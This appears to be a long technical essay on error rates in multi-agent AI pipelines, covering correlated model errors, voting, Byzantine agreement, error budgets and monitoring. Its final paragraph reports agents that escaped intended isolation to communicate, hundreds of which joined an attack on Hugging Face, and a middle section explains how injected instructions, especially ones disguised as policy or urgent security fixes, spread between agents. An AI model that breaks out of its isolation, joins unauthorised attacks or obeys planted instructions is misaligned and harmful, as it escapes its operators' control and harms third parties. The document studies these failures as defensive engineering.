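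Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for their particular problem, and that reliability estimates based on independence could therefore be far too optimistic. Much of the controversy arose because people read the result as a judgment on N-version programming in general.

### Why separate work produces shared failures

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) formalizes this by defining an input's difficulty as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it.

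If an input has difficulty d, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability d × d. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. So if p is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate:

P(both programs fail) = p² + variance of the difficulty

If the failures were independent, the probability of both occurring would be just p². They are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely for most software.

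Quite small differences in difficulty between inputs can make shared failures much more common. In one example, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 0.02%, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs makes failures about 100 times rarer, whereas under independence it would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

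As with MAKER, voting makes things worse where a wrong result is more likely than a right one, which here means on inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong. Extra voters help on the other inputs, so there can be a best number of voters, which is seven in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples. As the group grows, its error rate approaches the share of inputs that more than half of the programmers get wrong, with inputs that exactly half get wrong counted at half weight. In the example with five agents, that share is the 2%.

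Testing before a vote can help less than expected for the same reason. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Suppose a gate catches half of the agents' ordinary errors but none of their errors on misleading questions. Each agent's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the majority vote's error rate falls only from 2.5% to 2.1%.

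### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The study combined 23 models in five harnesses with three programming languages and gave each of the 69 combinations the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million further tests.

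Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Even so, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess looks smaller than in 1986, but the count doesn't distinguish tests that two programs failed from tests that many failed. The published figures are exactly consistent with 18 programs all failing the same 419 tests and one other pair failing the remaining ten.

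Most of the shared errors came from the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents.

Votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. That average makes voting look somewhat better than it is, because one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and a vote easily suppresses such an outlier. A vote can't suppress the circle mistake when two of the three programs share it, as happens in 31% of all possible trios. In groups of nine, a majority would still share the mistake about 19% of the time.

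None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed a test. Someone who knew this in advance would have done better to use one of them than to have a mixed group vote. But 11 programs for one specification don't show that Codex would be as reliable on another one.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Programs fail together only because of what their authors misunderstood. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in the models themselves, using thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, with mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

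Some of this agreement would arise even among unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had no known connection. Replacing every agent with a more accurate one can therefore lower the error rate while making the remaining errors more alike.

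The similarity also affects model reviewers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was often especially large for models from the grader's own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

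effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

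The task probably exaggerates the problem. People disagree on many of the items, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later panel of ten, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), was worth 3.5 votes.

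### Counting the questions that everyone gets wrong

The effective number of votes can hide the errors that matter most. In the example where 2% of questions mislead every agent, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.18, so a thousand agents are equivalent to about 5.4 independent ones. A majority of five independent agents would be wrong 0.9% of the time, but a majority of the thousand is still wrong 2% of the time.

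Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, measuring them in pairs cannot determine how often they all fail at once. Finding that rate requires counting the cases where all of them fail, and the rate caps the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers.

| Task | Models | Questions that all got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
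| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |

Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the measured correlation between pairs of models, and it predicts only about 2% for the mathematics questions. But the counts are small, and the 95% interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Questions with a faulty answer key would also look like shared failures.

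The zero for science is less reassuring than it looks because, with only a few options, some weak model will often guess right, and nobody can tell which one. When Chen gave models 79 of the science questions again without the options, every model failed the same ten. Most pipeline work is like the version without options. For example, a researcher agent looking up a copper price doesn't get four prices to choose from.

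*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. At least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain part of the gap. In Chen's experiments, votes among three models of unequal quality averaged 2 percentage points below the best of the three on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones.

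### Whether different models and prompts help

Using different models helps somewhat if they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three models of similar quality. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for answers from the same model and 0.42 for answers from different models. The mixed group was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average, though the gain ranged from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen split the samples. On mathematics, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

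Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. For models that interpret images, by contrast, *Hidden Clones* (2026) identifies architecture family as the main source of correlation. Whether mixing models reduces shared errors therefore depends on the kind of task, and operators have to measure error similarity themselves.

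In Kohli's experiments, rewording the prompt, reordering the answer options and sampling more randomly all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9 and made the panel slightly less accurate.

A model whose errors differ from those of other models can be worth including even if it isn't among the most accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a formula to combine the forecasts of 15 models. A model's weight in the formula correlated with how much its errors differed from the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and hardly at all with its accuracy. This result is only suggestive, since the study covered just 15 models and 94 questions. An operator choosing among reviewers could apply it by checking which one catches errors that the existing reviewers miss.

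No test of reasonable size can show that agents never fail together. If 300 test questions produce no shared failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million questions. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about aircraft-grade software, where the required failure rates are so low that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

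### Model, context and plan

Agents can share errors for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Agents that run on the same model share its habits and gaps in knowledge, so five copies may all confuse two copper contracts with similar names. Using a different model of similar quality or checking with ordinary software may help.

Agents with the same context make the same mistake because they read the same faulty text. If five researcher agents all take a price from a website that lists it wrongly, they will all report the same wrong price, even if each runs on a different model. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, errors in a shared input did far more damage than errors in one agent's input. The remedy is to send agents to separate sources and to make sure that the sources didn't copy from one another.

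A faulty plan or specification misleads every worker below it. If a planner asks for the price of copper in London when the customer wanted New York, the workers can all agree on the correct London price, which is useless to the customer. When a planner gets 1% of its instructions wrong, no vote among its workers can bring the error rate below 1%. Ron and colleagues found an example in the 1986 specification, which didn't say which of two methods to use to compute an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results in borderline cases, and some Gemini programs used a different method from the reference program. Adding workers doesn't fix an ambiguous instruction, so somebody has to compare the plan with the original request, or several planners have to interpret the request separately before any work starts.

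Reviewers can share all three with the agents they check. Cursor uses reviewers with different models and different views of the work, which addresses the first two. But a reviewer that takes its criteria from the same planner will still approve the London price.

### Errors that somebody plants

The errors discussed so far happen by accident, so it makes sense to describe them with average rates. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately. If 2% of inputs mislead all five agents, random inputs produce a wrong majority 2.5% of the time, but an attacker who knows one of the misleading inputs can submit it every time.

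Attackers can also choose where an error starts. In LangGraph, errors spread much further from the central agent than from a worker. Xie and colleagues' figures imply that an error that starts at a random agent in a team with three workers reaches about 32% of the agents on average. An attacker with access to the central agent can spread the error to 100% of them, and the average doesn't measure how hard that access is to get.

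The harm errors do also depends on when they occur. In the earlier illustration of limited repair capacity, the swarm had 50 open errors in its steady state and a tipping point at 100. An additional 51 errors spread over a week would have little effect, but 51 at once would push the total past 100, and errors would then accumulate faster than the agents could repair them. A single false figure just before a payment can also do more harm than a hundred false figures in an early draft.

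Many attacks on agents use injected instructions, which are commands hidden in material that an agent reads for another purpose, such as a web page or an email. A language model receives its task and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow a command in the material. If it includes the command in its output, the next agent may follow it too. The instruction spreads through the same handoffs as an accidental error, but the attacker wrote it to be obeyed and repeated.

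Wording can make a large difference to how often planted errors succeed. Xie and colleagues found that plain false claims had a low success rate, which would have been a very poor forecast of how often claims disguised as company policy or urgent security fixes succeeded. Those claims were statements, and agents may respond differently to commands.

### Agreement when some agents are traitors

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers systems whose parts may behave in the worst possible way. It describes generals around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may tell different people different things. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

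With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that his order was to retreat. If B is the traitor, the commander is loyal, so A must attack. But if the commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders, A receives the same messages and so still attacks. By the same reasoning, B follows his own order and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

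A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, and then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each of the other two still has two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants pass on their orders honestly, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

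When messages are unsigned, withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so withstanding one traitor takes four. If every general signs each message with a signature nobody can forge, B can't invent an order from the commander, and three generals can withstand one traitor.

Many pipelines don't need 3f + 1 agents, because their harness delivers every message and records who sent it. An agent can't tell the analyst one price and the reviewer another without leaving a trace. If the harness also counts the votes, 2f + 1 agents are enough to outvote f traitors. The 3f + 1 requirement matters when agents rely on one another's reports of what a third agent said, or when an attacker could control the harness itself. A signature proves who sent a message, but the price in it can still be wrong.

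### When one text turns every agent

Byzantine agreement theory makes no assumption about which participants are traitors or what they do, so it covers an attacker who chooses the best-connected agent and the most damaging moment. But it does require a limit on the number of traitors, which is hard to justify for AI agents.

Suppose a group of ten agents can tolerate three compromised members, and an injected instruction has a 5% chance of taking over any one agent. If the agents are compromised independently, the instruction takes over more than three only 0.1% of the time. If they run on the same model, read the same text and respond in the same way, it takes over all ten 5% of the time, and adding another hundred copies of the agent would not lower that chance. Once an attacker knows a text that works on that model, the chance is close to 100%.

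Using different models gives some protection, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that operators shouldn't treat them as fully independent defenses. Giving agents different contexts may be more useful. An agent that never reads a web page can't obey an instruction hidden in it. If a reviewer sees only the original task and another agent's proposed payment, an attacker's text can influence the reviewer only if it ends up in the payment request.

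However, a reviewer that doesn't read the source can't notice that a figure disagrees with it. A pipeline can have one agent read the web page and another decide what to do with the results. The first agent may return only a price, a unit and a date, and the harness rejects anything else, much as MAKER discards malformed answers. The attacker can still get a false price through, but can't fit an instruction to the next agent into a number.

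## Deciding what error rate is acceptable

Gates, votes and separate readers add work at every step, even though most steps contain no error. Whether they are worth it depends mainly on how much trouble an error causes when it is found late.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check takes 1 unit of computing or working time. Correcting an error takes 5 units if the check catches it at once, and 20 if somebody finds it later, because other agents then have to redo their work. If 2% of steps are wrong, checking every step saves an average of 0.02 × (20 − 5) = 0.3 units of correction per step. The check itself takes 1 unit, so it takes less time to let the errors through and repair them later. If correcting a late error takes 1,000 units, the check saves 0.02 × (1,000 − 5), or about 20 units per step, and is clearly worth doing.

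More generally, let p be the error rate, c the cost of a check, S the cost of an error that the check catches and L the cost of one that somebody finds later. Checking every step pays if:

p × (L − S) > c

At an error rate of 2%, this means that a late error has to cost more than 55 units. At 0.1%, it has to cost more than 1,005, so better agents can make a check uneconomic even when it guards against fairly serious errors. But a very low error rate doesn't justify skipping the check if the damage is large enough, as these invented figures for the copper example show:

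| Error | Error rate | Cost if found late | Saved per check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy formatting in a draft | 2% | 20 | 0.3 | No |
| Wrong price in the published report | 1% | 500 | 5 | Yes |
| Wrong quantity in a purchase order | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 | Yes |

The formula assumes that the check catches every error and never rejects sound work. In the earlier gate example, the check misses 20% of errors and rejects 5% of sound work. If each false alarm costs 5 and each late error costs 20, the false alarms cost slightly more than the check saves, so an operator shouldn't run it even if it were free. If each late error costs 1,000, the same check saves almost 16 units per step.

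The late cost also has to include any further errors that an open error causes. In the balance model's illustration, each open error caused 0.2 others, which raises the late cost from 20 to 25. If each caused 0.9 others, the late cost would be 200. Checking every step becomes the better choice once each error causes about 0.64 others, well below the level at which the steady state disappears.

The resulting rule is to tolerate errors that are cheap and reversible, and to put a gate in front of actions that are not. Averaging over all errors would obscure this. If 99 out of 100 late errors cost 20 units and the hundredth costs 100,000, the average is about 1,020, and the formula recommends checking everything. It is much cheaper to check only the steps that can cause the expensive error. The harness can usually recognise them, because an agent has to call a particular tool to make a payment,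 delete a database or email a customer. (An average cost is also no guide to what an attacker can do by choosing the most damaging step.)

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for deciding how much an agent may do by itself. It starts with the expected value of the work, then subtracts computing costs, the expected loss from failures and the human attention required. It treats security rules as limits that no gain can outweigh. Counting human attention separately makes sense, because a company can buy more computing power within minutes but can't hire reviewers that fast.

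Errors can stop being reversible as a pipeline speeds up. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes this problem at Google. The usual response to a faulty release is to go back to the last working version, but if agents have made dozens of other changes in the meantime, going back also removes their bug fixes and security patches. The paper recommends switches that turn off a single faulty function, and quick repairs of the fault itself. A team that tolerates errors because it can always undo them should therefore test whether it still can at its current speed.

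### Error budgets

Google has used a related method for its online services since long before AI agents. In site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed to keep these services running, a team sets a reliability target below 100%, called a service level objective. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, which the team may use up. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and, with a target of 99.99%, may fail 250 of them.

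Google argues against aiming for 100% reliability because each improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and users often can't notice it, since their phone or internet connection fails more often than the service does. In the chapter's example, a service has $1 million in revenue. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would prevent 0.09% of requests from failing. Those requests are worth $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

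Developers may release new versions until they use up the error budget. Releases then stop while the team works on reliability. This gives developers a reason to test more carefully when the budget is running low. It also settles arguments between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes, but only if the engineers have the authority to stop a release.

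*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets error budget rules for an online game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, all changes stop except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation. According to the policy, stopping changes is effective because changes cause about 70% of outages.

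The harm errors do depends on more than their total number. Google distinguishes a constant low rate of failures from an occasional complete outage, even though both can produce the same number of errors. In its example of an app for managing contacts, if some profile pictures fail to load, engineers can repair the fault while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it right to take the whole service down.

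Unlike a failed request, which is over once the user tries again, a faulty commit stays in the code, and other agents build on it. As in the balance model, the number of open errors can rise because repairs slow down, even if the agents' error rate does not increase. A pipeline's error budget therefore needs one limit for new errors and another for open ones.

### Attempts to budget for agents

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply error budgets to agents. The most detailed is Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification. Its default targets require an agent to complete 99.5% of its tasks, choose the right tool 99.9% of the time and comply with policy every time. When the budget runs out, the software can send an alert, stop the release of new agents, slow the agent down or cut it off. By default it only sends an alert, so the agent carries on as before unless an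 operator changes the setting. Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit with these functions in April 2026.

The draft also specifies alerts for when an agent uses up its budget too fast. A "burn rate" of 1 is supposed to mean that the budget will last until the end of the period, usually 30 days. Alerts go off at 2 and 10. But the formula divides the share of failed events by the permitted share per second. For an agent that fails exactly as often as permitted, the result is 2,592,000, the number of seconds in 30 days. Software that followed the draft literally would set off both alerts after any error.

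Its default limit for hallucinations (statements a model makes up) is 5%, and another language model judges the answers. If that judge wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, an agent that never hallucinates will still reach the limit. Google's error budgets work partly because a monitoring system can reliably detect whether a request succeeded. With agents, the operator first has to measure how often the judge is wrong.

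*The CASE Framework* (2026) links an agent's freedom to act to its remaining error budget. The agent may take on more while plenty of the budget is left, must submit more decisions to people as the budget shrinks, and gets no further freedom once it is gone. This is more gradual than stopping everything at once, but the same budget covers hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns. If each counts as one error, an otherwise reliable agent can exceed its authority a few times and stay within budget. It would be safer to give breaches of authority no budget at all.

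Google's own agents use a mixture of these ideas. Before an agent changes anything in a live service, software assesses the risk based on the service's remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that the agent may resolve minor incidents alone, but a person has to approve its actions in critical ones. If the risk looks unusually high, the software stops the agent from acting alone and refers the decision to a person. The paper reports that the agent has run on thousands of incidents, but not how often its actions were wrong, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement keeps errors within a budget.

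*From Craft to Constitution* (2025) uses the term "Reliability Budget" for an amount to invest in checks, whereas an error budget in Google's sense limits the errors themselves. The Reliability Budget is therefore closer to the cost comparison above. The checks range from a language model's opinion to formal logic, and an uncertain verdict from a cheap check triggers a stricter one or a review by a person.

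### The same rate at a larger volume

At an error rate of 0.1%, agents make 10 errors a day if they take 10,000 actions, and 1,000 if they take a million. Two people might be able to investigate 10 errors a day, but they could not investigate 1,000. If repair capacity stays fixed while output grows, the backlog of open errors can keep growing at an error rate that used to be harmless.

Error budgets are usually set as a rate, so the permitted number of errors grows with the number of actions. At an error rate of 0.1%, agents that take 10,000 actions a day make 10 errors. If the volume grows a hundredfold, they would have to lower the rate to 0.001% to keep the count at 10. Operators should set a maximum count wherever each error causes separate damage or needs a person's time, and use a rate only where the capacity to repair errors grows with output.

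He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show how such growth looks in practice. They studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a developer submits for review. In April 2026, active developers submitted 44.3 each on average, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company as a whole submitted 3.1 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. (Not all of the increase is due to AI. The researchers' main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46.)

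The quality indicators barely moved, but the counts behind them rose. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the code fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers estimate that the average developer submitted 1.4 times as many of these reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, which implies that the reversal share fell by about a fifth. If it fell that much across the company, 3.1 times the volume would still mean about 2.4 times as many reversals. By the same rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that nobody merged rose about fivefold.

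The number of people who reviewed pull requests grew only 1.5-fold, so they covered a smaller share of them, and automated review took over much of the work:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

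Multiplying the first row by the growth in volume gives about nine times as many pull requests that went through without human review. People can undo a change only after they notice a problem, so a flat rate of reversals may mean that quality held up or that more errors went unnoticed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code, and they claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse. Review is thin in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI in those projects had received no review or comment from anyone else.

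### How much a clean test proves

Before an operator can compare an error rate with a target, someone has to measure it. Suppose an agent completes 300 trials without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a rate of 1% is barely compatible with the result, and higher rates are increasingly implausible.

If n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, which is 2.996/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credit it to the statistician James Hanley. They apply it to samples of more than 30.

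| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 trials | Upper limit after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

An operator who wants to confirm an error rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without an error, and a single error raises the requirement to more than 4,700. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but if an agent always fails on the same kinds of task, those results provide little more evidence than 30 would.

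Adding the upper limits on separate agents' error rates gives too high a limit for their combined rate, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes for medical risks. If each of four agents completes 300 independent trials without an error, each has an upper limit of 1%, and these add up to 4%. But if the combined rate were 4%, the chance of no errors in all 1,200 trials would be less than one in 100,000. The correct limit for the combined rate is about 1%. Running the complete pipeline 300 times without an error gives the same limit more directly and also covers errors at the handoffs.

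### Noticing when the rate drifts

A test measures the rate at one time. To see whether it stays level, an operator can use a control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factory production at Bell Labs in the 1920s. The chart plots the number of errors in each period and marks how far that number would normally vary by chance. If agents make n changes per hour and a share p of them is faulty, the usual limits are:

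np ± 3 × √(np(1 − p))

At 1,000 changes an hour and an error rate of 2%, the average is 20 errors an hour and the limits are about 7 and 33. An hour with 30 errors is no reason to act, even though it is 50% above average. A steady process very rarely produces 35 errors in an hour, so that many would be a reason to act.

Larger changes show up sooner. If the error rate rises to 3%, it takes about four hours on average for an hourly count to exceed the upper limit. If it rises to 2.5%, it takes closer to a day. Operators can detect slow drift sooner by also looking for long runs on one side of the average, such as eight hours in a row with more than 20 errors.

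The limits assume that errors are independent. When one bad change to a shared component produces 15 errors at once, the chart gives an alarm even though the agents make such changes no more often than before. That alarm is still useful, since a burst can push a pipeline past its tipping point. A small pipeline may produce too few errors for the chart to show a change quickly. At 100 actions a day and a 0.1% error rate, there is one error every ten days on average, and it would take months to notice that the rate had doubled.

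A steady error rate can still be too high. The control limits are calculated from the pipeline's own past results, so a pipeline that has always got 10% of its work wrong will stay within them. Whether 10% is tolerable depends on the cost comparison. The number of open errors also needs its own chart.

### Errors that nobody detects

An error-rate chart includes only detected errors. If checks catch 80% of errors and the true rate is 2%, the chart shows 1.6%. If the checks later catch only 40%, the chart shows 0.8%, and the error rate appears to have halved though the true rate is still 2%.

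*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a system of agents in daily use, reports that 67 of the operators' checks had been running on empty text for months, so they could not have detected anything. The operators now plant violations to see whether the checks respond. The results of such tests can also be used to correct the chart. If a check catches 80 out of 100 planted errors, dividing the detected rate by 0.8 estimates the true rate, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

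Operators can also estimate how many errors remain by comparing two checks on the same work. Suppose the first check finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second check found half of the first one's errors, so it presumably finds about half of all errors, which makes the total about 60. Together, the checks found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. This only works if the checks miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, as language models often do, both will find the easy ones and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

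Errors can also go uncounted because somebody misclassified them. Under Thurgood's policy, if misclassified errors would have pushed the service over its error budget, the team has to work on reliability as though they had counted. A coding pipeline could apply the same rule to bugs that agents wrongly closed as duplicates or as somebody else's responsibility.

### Loose and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why some technologies have serious accidents despite many safety measures. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others. A summary of the same name by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, adds that once a process in such a system starts, it has to finish within a certain time. A loosely coupled system has fewer or weaker connections, so it can absorb a failure while people work out what happened.

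Perrow's second factor is interactive complexity, which means that failures can combine in unexpected ways. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, his theory holds that systems with both factors will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. If he is right, a low rate of small errors does not protect such systems, because a few ordinary errors will eventually combine to cause a disaster.

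Researchers at Berkeley disagreed. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues began in the mid-1980s to study high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises a 1991 paper by two of the researchers, La Porte and Consolini, who had observed air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear aircraft carriers and an electricity grid. All three were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted. Such organisations still make errors, but they train constantly, rehearse failures and investigate near-misses.

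The dispute remains unresolved. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already succeeded, so its studies can't show how often others with the same habits have accidents anyway. *High reliability organizations* (2019) treats it as an open question whether any practices reliably prevent accidents or whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality". Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools.

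Perrow's advice is easier to follow with agents than in a nuclear plant, which can't pause a reaction for an hour while somebody checks a reading. A pipeline's designers can largely choose how tightly its steps are coupled. If the harness holds every payment for an hour before sending it, an error that would have cost 1,000 units may cost only 20 to cancel, and the operator may no longer need to check every payment. Separate packages and frozen copies of the code similarly loosen the coupling between coding agents. The habits of high-reliability organisations take more work to transfer, because an agent that starts with an empty context has no record of earlier near-misses. Somebody has to record the errors the gates catch and change the instructions or tests accordingly.

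Agents can also become coupled in ways their designers did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, so the average rate of misconduct would have looked low, but the danger came from agents recruiting and helping one another. To detect something similar, operators would have to monitor which agents communicate and how many are doing the same unauthorised thing.
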